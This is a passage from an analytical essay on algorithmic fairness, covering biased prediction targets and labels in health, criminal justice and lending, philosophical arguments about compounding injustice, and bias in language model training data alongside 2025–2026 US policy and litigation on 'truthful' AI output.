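The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A retrained tool would not achieve that, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no tool can know in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, each with a different target. The results below are for the top 3% of patients by score.

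| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, a smaller increase than in the simulation. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and costs. With that version, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score was 84% smaller.

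### Why need was the right target

Predicting costs made some sense, because saving money is one purpose of these programmes. If a hospital only wanted to find its most expensive patients, costs would be the correct label, and critics would have to object to the aim instead. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital. So even a hospital that cared only about money should have predicted avoidable costs, which would have raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21%.

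Expected benefit is a more serious alternative to need, since a hospital presumably wants to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most. Benefit is the difference between a patient's outcome with the programme and without it, and no patient's file contains both outcomes. Developers therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the programme would prevent one emergency admission for a patient with six conditions and two admissions for a patient with three conditions. Someone who gives priority to the sickest would choose the first patient, while someone who wants to prevent as many emergencies as possible would choose the second. Obermeyer and colleagues do not try to settle this, and use need as their standard because it is the tool's stated goal. That is enough to show that costs were the wrong label, but it does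 not show that need would still be the right one if somebody found a good way to measure benefit.

Measuring benefit might also bring back the original gap. A patient who can't get time off work has low medical costs for her level of illness and may gain less from extra appointments.

The count of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for need, because it includes only diagnosed conditions and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. If Black patients' conditions are more likely to go undiagnosed, the real gap in illness was larger than the study found.

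### Arrests as a record of crime

The COMPAS tool is used to predict reoffending, which its makers define as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". As Jacobs and Wallach point out, this definition leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts commit a crime. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in the district they patrol heavily and 30% in the other, so for every 1,000 residents the records list 120 offenders in the first and 60 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate people from the heavily patrolled district as twice as risky. If the patrols stay the same, later arrests will seem to confirm its ratings. Comparing the model with another tool would not expose the mistake if that tool was also trained on arrests.

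However, unequal arrests do not prove unequal policing. If one district had 200 offenders and the other had 100, and police caught 60% of them in both, the records would again show 120 and 60 arrests. Distinguishing unequal policing from unequal offending requires evidence about crime that doesn't come from arrests.

One partial remedy is to count only arrests for violent crime, which many scholars think policing practices distort less. The tool then no longer predicts crimes such as burglary, so a court that adopts this remedy has to decide that it can do without those predictions.

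The same problem affects records of past offences, which such tools use as inputs. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus add that plea bargaining distorts these records, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty to get a lighter sentence. Deleting all the data that past bias may have affected could leave almost nothing to learn from. Kusner and Loftus propose modelling how the bias got into the records and estimating its size, though this depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the records.

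Jacobs and Wallach conclude that COMPAS, by using arrest data, "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". That goes too far, because whether the tool makes things worse depends on what judges would have done without it. They would still see arrest records, and might read them with their own prejudices.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some labels are missing because of earlier decisions. A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if a judge releases him, and a law school never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

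In the first lending example, the lender approved 440 of group B's 1,000 applicants, and 320 of them repaid. The lender doesn't know how many of the other 560 would have repaid, so it can conclude only that the repayment rate for the whole group would have been between 32%, if none of them would have, and 88%, if all of them would have. The true figure was 40%. The lender would guess 73% if it judged the whole group by its borrowers, and 32% if it counted everyone it refused as a defaulter.

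The lender could learn more by approving some of the people it normally refuses. If it approved 56 of the 560 at random, about 8 would repay and 48 would not. Because a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the experiment would cost about 280 times the profit on one repaid loan, and it would leave 48 people with debts they could not pay. The lender might then stop refusing some good applicants. A court could also learn by releasing defendants at random, but potential victims of crime would bear the risk. How much risk people should have to bear for better data is a moral question.

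### Whose judgement becomes the label

No record exists of whether a message is offensive, so developers pay people, called annotators, to judge examples. When annotators disagree, developers often use the majority's judgement.

Suppose one person in five finds a certain phrase offensive, and a developer asks five people chosen at random to label it. The majority will call it offensive only about 6% of the time, so the training data will almost always record it as harmless, even if the people who object are mostly those it insults. People who don't speak a dialect can also make the opposite mistake, labelling a word as an insult when the dialect's speakers use it affectionately.

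Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between annotators out of their framework because they consider it less relevant to quantitative measures. That is reasonable for costs or arrests, but not for software that learns from human opinions. Even then, perfect agreement would show only that the annotators share a view. If none of them speaks the dialect they are labelling, they might all mislabel it in the same way.

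Whose label should count depends partly on what the label is for. A website that wants to predict complaints should ask a cross-section of its users, while one that wants to protect people from abuse has more reason to ask the people it targets, though they may disagree among themselves. A developer can also keep all the answers instead of reducing them to one label, but someone still has to decide how many objections are enough to remove a message. The same questions arise when a language model is the judge, a practice to which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

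### A strict debt collector

Mistaken labels can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose the lender tests its model on 2,000 past borrowers whose outcomes are all on file, and gets the same figures as in the first lending example. It then discovers that 100 of the 600 recorded defaulters in group B were counted as defaulters only because a debt collector logged late payments more strictly in B's neighbourhoods. Those 100 borrowers had repaid by the standard the lender applied to everyone else.

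How the rates change depends on which of these 100 people the model would have approved. It would approve 20 of them if it treated them like other recorded defaulters, and 80 if it treated them like other repayers.

| | Group A | Group B as recorded | Group B corrected, 20 approved | Group B corrected, 80 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
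| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| Share of approved who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% | 90.9% |

The recorded labels showed equal error rates. If the model would approve only 20 of the 100, it actually refuses 32% of group B's repayers and only 20% of group A's. This is more likely if the model has learned from the collector's entries that living in one of B's neighbourhoods predicts default. If the model would approve 80, the false negative rates are equal, but group B's approved borrowers repay more often than group A's, which suggests that the model applies a higher standard to group B.

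Correcting the labels does not help applicants until the lender trains a new model. If that model again approved 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in each group, it would approve 50% of group B. The ratio of selection rates would rise from 0.786 to 0.893.

Clearly, the lender should apply one standard to everyone, but this doesn't determine which standard. Perhaps its written rule says that anyone 90 days late is a defaulter, and the strict collector followed it while the others let people off. Then group B's labels were right, and the lender should relabel the people in group A who were let off as defaulters. Or it might decide that the leniency was sensible and change the rule.

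### Whether these are just quality problems

A statistician might say that none of this needs moral philosophy, because small samples, bad proxies and careless records are ordinary quality problems that experts know how to look for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which its creators tested on hospital readmission models, includes an item on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before a product reached patients.

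Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. That figure is wrong on any view of what a monthly income is. Experts could have caught the error by checking whether the total changed with the window's starting date, and people who disagree about how generous benefits should be could have accepted the correction.

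The objection works less well where the purpose of the data is unclear or in dispute. An expert can work out how many extra files the lender would need for equal accuracy, but not whether the lender should pay for them. The checklist's item about proxies is a good one, but answering it requires a view about what the programme is for. The health tool had even passed the usual quality checks. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted costs.

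## Accurate data about an unjust world

In the debt collector example, 100 members of group B were recorded as defaulters even though they had repaid by the standard the lender applied to everyone else. Suppose instead that the collector was even-handed and these 100 people really did default, because employers paid them less than members of group A for the same work. With equal pay, they would have repaid.

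The lender's files look the same in both cases, with 400 repayers and 600 defaulters in group B. Now suppose the lender relabels the 100 people as repayers and trains a new model, which approves 80% of the people labelled as repayers and 20% of the rest. The next 1,000 applicants from group B are just like the last. (The old model approved 20 of the 100.)

| Group B | Recording error | Wage discrimination |
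|---|---|---|
| Old model: borrowers who repay | 340 of 440 | 320 of 440 |
| New model: borrowers who repay | 400 of 500 | 320 of 500 |

The new model makes 60 more loans either way. The extra borrowers all repay if the old labels were wrong, and all default if the labels were right.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman draws the same distinction in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2023). She explains that past injustice sometimes makes data inaccurate, and then better data will help. At other times it changes people's actual skills, health or wealth, and better data won't change those.

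Correct files can still be biased by the standard of a just society. This matters to the lender only if it has a reason to use that standard. Relabelling is a poor way to apply it because it puts 100 false entries in the file, which can reasonably be called falsification. The lender could instead keep the true labels and lower its threshold, though doing so for group B alone would be disparate treatment.

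### Two assumptions about what data show

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes decisions like the lender's using three "spaces". Each space is a collection of people or decisions, with a distance between every pair that represents how much the two differ for the purpose at hand.

- The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as a college applicant's perseverance.
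- The observed space contains what someone has measured, such as the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about perseverance.
- The decision space contains the results, such as admission or a predicted grade.

"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" calls a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. Nobody can check this directly because the construct space is unobservable, so a college has to assume something about how that space relates to the observed space.

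One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get," is that the distances between people are nearly the same in the observed space as in the construct space. Another, "we're all equal," is that every group has nearly the same distribution of qualities in the construct space. Under this second assumption, a large observed gap between groups must come from how they were measured. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them.

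Suppose group A averages 60 on a college's entrance test and group B averages 50, with the same spread in each. If the scores accurately reflect ability in both groups, two students who score 58 are equally able, and the college should use one cutoff for everyone. If ability is distributed the same way in both groups, a student from B who scores 58 is as able as a student from A who scores 68. The college should then admit the same share of each group, for example with cutoffs of 60 for A and 50 for B.

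Each method is unfair if the other's assumption is true. If the scores are right, separate cutoffs are a mistake because the college admits a student from B who scores 52 and rejects one from A who scores 58. If the groups are equal, a single cutoff of 60 wrongly rejects a student from B who scores 58.

We can't tell from the scores which assumption is correct. A gap of 10 points could be entirely real, entirely a distortion, or a mix, such as 4 points real and 6 points distortion. In the mixed case, a single cutoff underrates group B, and equal admission rates overrate it. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that distortion can add to a real difference, but say that in practice, people who suspect distortion often assume the groups are equal because they know so little about the construct space.

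Evidence from outside the scores can sometimes help. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African American students. This is a reason to doubt the scores as a measure of ability. But such evidence is useful only if the college has decided which ability it wants to measure. It might care about what applicants have achieved by the time they apply, their potential at birth, or what they would have achieved if they had all grown up in the same social class.

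"We're all equal" also has two meanings, which Friedler and colleagues treat together because the mathematics is the same. It can mean that the groups are in fact equal, or that a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from things outside people's control. In the wage case, members of group B do default more often, so the factual claim is false and only the moral claim could support equal approval rates by the lender. Measuring repayment could not confirm or refute that moral claim.

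### Measures that a flawless predictor always passes

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness measure bias preserving if a model that reproduces every label exactly will always satisfy it. They call the measure bias transforming if such a model can violate it.

A flawless predictor of repayment would make no errors, so it would have equal error rates and satisfy predictive parity. Both measures are therefore bias preserving. Equal selection rates are bias transforming, because the predictor would still approve more of group A than of group B. These classifications don't depend on why 600 people in group B default. Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of 20 measures listed in a 2018 review as bias preserving.

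An auditor who checks only error rates accepts the labels as the right standard, perhaps without noticing. Wachter and colleagues object that this can carry old injustices into new decisions without anyone having to justify them. They grant that someone who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality could reject this objection.

One example comes from England, where the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams in 2020. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that based students' grades partly on their school's past results. It gave strong students at schools with weak past results lower marks than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. That corrected a mistake about individual students but did not address the unequal schooling behind the past results.

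Bias-transforming measures can hide injustice too. Conditional demographic parity, for example, requires groups to have equal approval rates among people who share a chosen attribute, such as salary. Suppose two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B earn more than a certain amount, and a lender approves only those people. Group B's approval rate is half of group A's, but the lender passes the test because it treats people with the same salary alike. If employers underpay group B, comparing people with the same salary hides the effect of that discrimination. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers could choose whichever attribute suits them, and recommend publishing the choice so that others can dispute it.

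The name "bias preserving" can also be misleading, because how much injustice such a measure preserves depends on the target variable. A flawless predictor of illness would satisfy equal error rates, which is one of these measures, but a hospital that used the predictor would probably offer extra help to more Black patients than one that used predicted costs.

### Deciding as if the world were different

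Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Since no two people are alike in every way, someone has to decide which differences matter for a given decision. Income, for example, matters when setting taxes but not when punishing murder. Someone also has to decide which attributes to protect and how much treatment should vary with the relevant differences.

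Protecting an attribute can change who counts as equal. If race affects a person's chance of reoffending, for instance through education or where they live, society may decide to take responsibility for that effect instead of assigning it to the individual. Bothmann and colleagues propose that a court should then use the chance the person would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome.

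Nobody has data from such a world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by "warping" real data. Suppose the median income is £30,000 in group A and £24,000 in group B. The lender would treat an applicant with group B's median income as if she earned £30,000, and would move someone at group B's 90th percentile to group A's 90th percentile. It would then train and test its model on the altered data. People keep their rank within their group, which Bothmann and colleagues see as a way to respect individual merit.

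*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that the imagined world has much in common with "we're all equal", because outcomes have the same distribution in every group. But the imagined world derives this equality from claims about causes, which are hard to check. Bothmann and colleagues say one can at least judge the altered data qualitatively, and they leave better tests to future work.

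Warping can also adjust incomes that were already fair. If one large employer underpaid half of group B and everyone else paid fairly, warping would raise the other half's incomes too. It also treats group A's incomes as just, though under equal pay group A might have earned less and group B more.

### Making victims worse off again

A lender could use these methods to discount the effects of an injustice, but they don't explain why the lender should. Hellman offers a reason that applies to the lender.

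1. Employers wronged members of group B by paying them less for the same work.
2. As a result, some of them are less likely to repay a loan.
3. If the lender refuses them for that reason, it makes them worse off again.
4. Anyone who deals with victims of an injustice has a reason not to make them worse off by acting on its effects.
5. So the lender has a reason not to refuse them.

Decisions based on accurate data about the effects of an injustice can make its victims worse off, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* describes her example of a woman whose partner abuses her. Abuse raises the woman's risk of dying, so a life insurer has an incentive to charge her more. The insurer is right about the risk, but the higher price still seems unjust.

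Hellman's principle gives the lender a reason to avoid compounding injustice, but other reasons can outweigh it. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) discusses a 1969 case in which a US appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that kept African American workers out of better-paid jobs. The court still allowed whatever safety and efficiency required. A lender could similarly argue that it has to avoid ruinous losses, but it would still have to look for affordable ways to approve more people.

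The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the principle is as plausible as it looks. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he argues that some of its appeal comes from a different duty, that of proportionality. One way to test the principle is to compare two applicants who are equally poor and equally likely to default. An employer underpaid one of them, and the other lost her savings in a flood. If refusing the flood victim seems just as bad as refusing the underpaid worker, then what matters is hardship, whatever caused it. The insurance example doesn't settle this, since many people would also object to charging more for an inherited illness.

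### Inequality that follows group lines

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, gives a different reason, based on future harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that social and economic inequality does harm when it tracks traits like race. If accurate predictions help maintain that pattern, banks and others who use them have a reason to care.

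The two arguments apply to different people. Suppose a member of group B has just arrived from abroad, and no employer has ever underpaid her. Hellman's principle gives the lender no reason to discount her risk because of past wages, but refusing her could still add to the pattern. Now suppose a member of group A is poor because his employer cheated him. Refusing him would compound an injustice, but it wouldn't widen the gap between the groups.

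Eidelson's argument requires evidence about consequences, but not proof of who wronged whom. If extra loans leave group B poorer, the argument counts against making them.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, argue that compounding injustice can't explain why some uses of accurate data seem worse than others. They compare two systems for deciding where to send police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical crime data. The other responds to reports of violent crime by searching footage from nearby cameras, part of a network spread evenly across the city.

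If segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more police there. Both will therefore expose innocent residents to more stops and searches, and both compound an injustice. But Loi and colleagues think that the forecasts are less fair, because they depend on injustice in a way that the footage does not. They propose a test with four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence a sign of the outcome.
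2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of an injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without it, and ask whether the evidence would still be a sign of the outcome.
4. If so, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

For the crime data, they describe a chain that starts with redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Redlining leads to segregation, disinvestment, underfunded schools, unemployment, poverty and then crime. They argue that without redlining and segregation, a neighbourhood's past crime would probably be a poor guide to its future crime, so the data fail. Footage passes because a camera would record a crime equally well in a just society. Historical data on thefts at a busy station also pass, because crowds would attract pickpockets even in a just society.

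Loi and colleagues conclude that people should be more cautious about using evidence to impose burdens when injustice explains what the evidence shows. Using the same evidence to help people is different, because if injustice explains why a neighbourhood has more crime, that is an extra reason to give it better street lighting or pay for mediation.

Nobody knows what a just society would look like. Loi and colleagues reply that we only need to be reasonably confident about it. They say that eyewitnesses would almost certainly still be useful in such a society, and that a person's ZIP code would probably no longer predict creditworthiness. The second claim seems hasty, because rich and poor people might live in different places even without racial segregation, and a ZIP code would then still help predict income.

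The test also seems to give the lender no reason to ignore income, even though underpaid borrowers are the people Hellman's principle is supposed to protect. Loi and colleagues discuss a drug that works less well in people with diabetes, which is more common in deprived communities. Diabetes passes the test because the drug would work less well for diabetics in a just society too. Low income seems to pass for the same reason, since people with less money would still find it harder to repay if there were no wage discrimination. Loi and colleagues accept that refusing the drug to diabetics can compound injustice, so their test can supplement Hellman's principle but not replace it.

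### Whether the lender should pay for what employers did

The lender could object that it never underpaid anyone. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the 60 extra loans in the wage case would cost it 360 times the profit on one repaid loan. Its shareholders would bear that cost, or its other borrowers would pay it through higher interest rates, and most of them did nothing wrong either.

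Neither Hellman nor Eidelson argues that the lender caused the injustice. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* treats its principle against compounding injustice as a duty about how to treat victims now, distinct from duties to make society more just or to compensate for past wrongs. Similarly, the fact that the insurer didn't abuse the woman doesn't make it fair to charge her more.

This is a good reply to the claim that the lender has no reason at all to help, but it doesn't show how much the lender should pay. That question is easier in the insurance example because an insurer can spread a small cost over many customers. A lender whose competitors refuse risky applicants might have to stop lending altogether.

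### Loans that harm the borrower

A more troubling objection is that ignoring a real risk can hurt the people it is meant to help. Wachter and colleagues warn that requiring equal approval rates could lead a lender to offer people loans that their wages are too low to repay. More of them might then go bankrupt, which would make inequality worse.

Researchers call such later effects delayed impact, after *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Lydia Liu and colleagues. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Requiring equal approval rates can therefore lower a disadvantaged group's average score.

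Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting subtracts 100. Under the old model in the wage case, group B's 320 repayers gain 16,000 points and its 120 defaulters lose 12,000, so the average for all 1,000 applicants rises by 4 points. Under the new model, 180 people default and lose 18,000 points, and the average falls by 2. But if the original labels were wrong, the new model raises the average gain from 7 points to 10.

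The lender may still have reason to act. With these numbers, a loan raises a borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%, but it is profitable on average only above 86%. Lowering the lender's threshold from 86% to 67% would, on average, help the applicants in between, whom the lender has a financial reason to refuse. Lowering it further would start to do harm. A loan to someone with a 67% chance of repaying loses the lender, on average, 1.3 times what a repaid loan earns.

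The lender could also change the loan, for example by offering smaller instalments that some underpaid borrowers might be able to repay. To find those borrowers, it needs accurate predictions of who will struggle, which is another reason not to relabel defaulters. Credit scores are also only one measure of harm. A loan for training could raise someone's income years later, while someone else could lose their home after a default.

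### Which wrongs to undo

Almost everything in a loan application has a history that includes some injustice. Applicants may be poor because of bad schools, a parent's illness, class prejudice or a war their grandparents fled. A lender can't correct for all of this, and it is hard to say where it should stop.

In *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) avoid having to define an ideal world by using a bias-preserving standard. They studied how visible male and female professors are in search engines and publication databases, and asked only whether these systems add to existing differences. A bias-transforming standard would require an ideal world for comparison. They argue that people with different values could not agree on one and that no dataset could measure it.

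Bothmann and colleagues would reply that the law already lists protected attributes. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but the list may leave out sources of injustice such as social class. And because their warping method removes every effect of a protected attribute, it would also remove differences that no injustice caused. If women on average chose to work fewer hours and earned less as a result, warping would correct for that as well as for unequal pay.

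A better reply is that a lender doesn't need a complete list to act on a clear case. People who disagree about inherited wealth can still agree that paying someone less for the same work because of their race is wrong. Even then, the size of the correction is uncertain. The repayment rate with equal pay would be 45% if unequal pay caused 50 of the defaults in group B, and 55% if it caused 150.

Using a bias-preserving standard is also a choice, because it leaves existing injustice uncorrected. That may be reasonable when studying search results, where the aim is to find out what bias the search engine adds. It needs more defence when it means that someone who was underpaid can't get a loan.

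### Leaving redress to the state

Someone might accept that group B deserves redress but say it should come from the government. Courts could make employers pay the missing wages, or parliament could fund compensation from taxes. Either would reach people who never apply for a loan, without leaving anyone in debt. If the wages arrived in time, the 100 people in the example would repay their loans, and the lender wouldn't have to ignore any risk.

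Lippert-Rasmussen's *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* offers some support for this view. He argues that being disadvantaged in one respect isn't unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He also points out that group averages don't show how benefits and harms are distributed within a group. A lender could equalize approval rates by lending to the best-paid members of group B, who may need help least.

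The first of these arguments helps the lender only if the overall distribution is just. If employers still underpay group B and the government has done nothing about it, the lender can't use compensation that nobody has paid to justify refusing a loan. Hellman could add that declining to make victims worse off is different from compensating them. But if declining to make them worse off means approving loans at a loss, the difference may not matter much to the lender.

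The objection that redress is someone else's responsibility is even weaker when the government itself uses the data. A city that helped segregate its neighbourhoods can't raise that objection when it uses old crime figures to decide where to send patrols.

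## Language models and the dispute over truthful output

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people mostly wrote for other purposes, whereas a lender's files describe particular people and can be checked for accuracy. The models are first trained to predict the next word, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Their answers can be false, unfair to some group, or both. In 2026 the US government argued that companies that try to make the answers fairer may be deceiving their customers.

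### Whose writing counts

A lender can check whether its sample is representative by comparing it with a list of all its borrowers. Nobody has such a list for text, and it isn't obvious what the list should contain. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and 20 of them write 90% of what the town publishes online. A random sample of words would represent the town's writing, but 90% of it would come from those 20 people. Giving every resident equal space would reduce their share to 2% and come closer to representing the town's people, though it would still miss anyone who publishes nothing.

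People also don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so even a representative collection of news would make crashes seem more common than they are. A collection can also mention Muslims often but contain little writing by Muslims.

The right mix of training data depends on what the model is for. A model that answers medical questions should learn more from medical journals than from internet forums, even though far more people write in forums. A model that has to understand how patients describe their symptoms also needs the forums.

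The think tank FDD complains in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that state-aligned media are overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. State outlets publish a great deal, don't need to charge readers, and share their articles widely. A model trained on free and plentiful text will therefore be trained on more material from some governments than from their critics. But calling this overrepresentation requires a judgement about how much weight these outlets deserve, which FDD presumably bases on their reliability rather than their share of the web.

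### What filters remove

Before training a language model, developers remove web pages that look obscene, badly written or useless. These filters can remove more of some groups' writing than others'.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers had built for training language models. The Google researchers had deleted every page that contained any word from a list of about 400, most of them obscene or sexual. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of each page, and found that this filtering had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English typical of Hispanic writers, but only 6% of pages in English typical of white writers. The figures are rough because the software had learned to recognise dialects from tweets rather than web pages.

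The list also removed many pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The team read small samples of these pages and judged 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" to be neither offensive nor sexual. A developer might reasonably leave out the other pages, which made up most of each sample.

Later filters score text for quality instead of looking for single words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favoured pages resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books. When they tried it on articles from American high school newspapers, it gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably give higher scores to news sources with a good record of factual accuracy, so it is hard to defend the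 filter as just selecting for truth.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Li Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters using 10.3 million self-descriptions written by website creators. Some of the quality filters mainly selected pages on certain topics, and filters meant to keep only English pages missed English from some parts of the world.

The studies show that calling a filter a "quality filter" doesn't establish which qualities it selects for, or whether its users need them. They don't prove that a finished chatbot treats anyone worse, because a model might still learn a dialect well from the pages the filter keeps, or from later training.

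### Where groups really differ

Many tests of bias in language models give the model two similar questions about different groups and count any difference between its answers as a fault. This works badly when the groups differ in a way that matters to the question.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), by Angelina Wang and colleagues, tests for the opposite fault, which is treating groups alike when they should be distinguished. Under US law, for example, only men can be drafted into the military, so a model that treats men and women alike when asked about the draft is wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it does not. They measured how often a model drew a distinction when it should have, and how often the distinctions it drew were warranted.

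A model that always answers "no difference" would get half of these questions right, but it would get a perfect score on a conventional test, where "no difference" is always the right answer. Of the ten models tested, two, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, had near-perfect scores on existing fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 out of 1 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias tended to make them worse at recognising real differences. These models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, so newer ones may do better, but that would not fix the weakness in the conventional tests.

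Four of the eight sets of questions concern facts, such as who can be drafted, and the other four concern values. Wang and colleagues suggest, for instance, that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists. Someone who rejects that judgement could discard the questions about values but would still have to accept that the models got facts wrong.

This gives some support to the complaint the US government was about to make, because it shows that trying to remove bias from a model can result in output that contradicts a fact.

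### Why there is no untouched model to go back to

A model trained only to predict text is not much use for answering questions. It may keep writing without stopping, or continue a question with more questions. Developers have to train it further, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer, so leaving models unadjusted to output what they have learned is not a practical remedy.

Three campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued to the government that no stage of building a language model is purely factual (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026). The law firm ZwillGen makes the same objection in its article *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026).

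Building a language model involves judgement, but that doesn't make every output a matter of opinion. A history teacher also has to choose what to teach, and can still get a date wrong.

*Justice After Identity*, a draft from October 2026, is more useful here because it separates several things that people call bias in a language model. A model may repeat a common association that is accurate but harmful. It may seem politically biased because it rejects a falsehood that one side believes. Or it may have absorbed the outlook of the institutions that produced its training text and present that outlook as neutral reason. For example, a model that always appeals to rights, inclusion and tolerance may be expressing something like cosmopolitan liberalism. Those values may be good, but calling the model unbiased would make one moral outlook the standard for judging the others.

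The draft's claim that allegations of bias are really claims about justice also applies to conservative critics of chatbots. Someone who objects that a chatbot is "woke" usually believes it should treat people a certain way, such as without regard to race. The claim doesn't apply when the complaint is only that the chatbot said something untrue, just as it doesn't apply to the self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh.

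### Two executive orders

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Their developers must not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for or can readily see them. One of Trump's examples was a system that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them.

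A request for a picture of the Founding Fathers is a good example, because there are records of what they looked like and the user has not asked to see a fairer version of the country.

The order is harder to apply to some of the ideas it names as ideological, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. People use these terms politically, but also to make factual claims. Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot why the hospital software described earlier gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. A complete answer would explain that Black patients' care cost less, and that doctors' prejudices may be one reason. A vendor that removed this explanation to look neutral would make the answer less truthful.

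Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the order may be lawful, since a government can generally choose what it buys. They object to applying the same ideas to products that companies sell to everyone else.

Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, seeking to replace differing state laws on AI with a single national policy. In the order, he argues that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs.

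### *xAI v. Weiser*

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over that law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six constitutional claims. It alleged that the law forces developers to give up the objective search for truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. To show that the state was taking sides, xAI pointed out that the law's definition of discrimination exempts efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

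The exemption does suggest that Colorado's legislators thought some unequal treatment was acceptable. It doesn't show that they required anyone to make a false statement, because an exemption only permits conduct.

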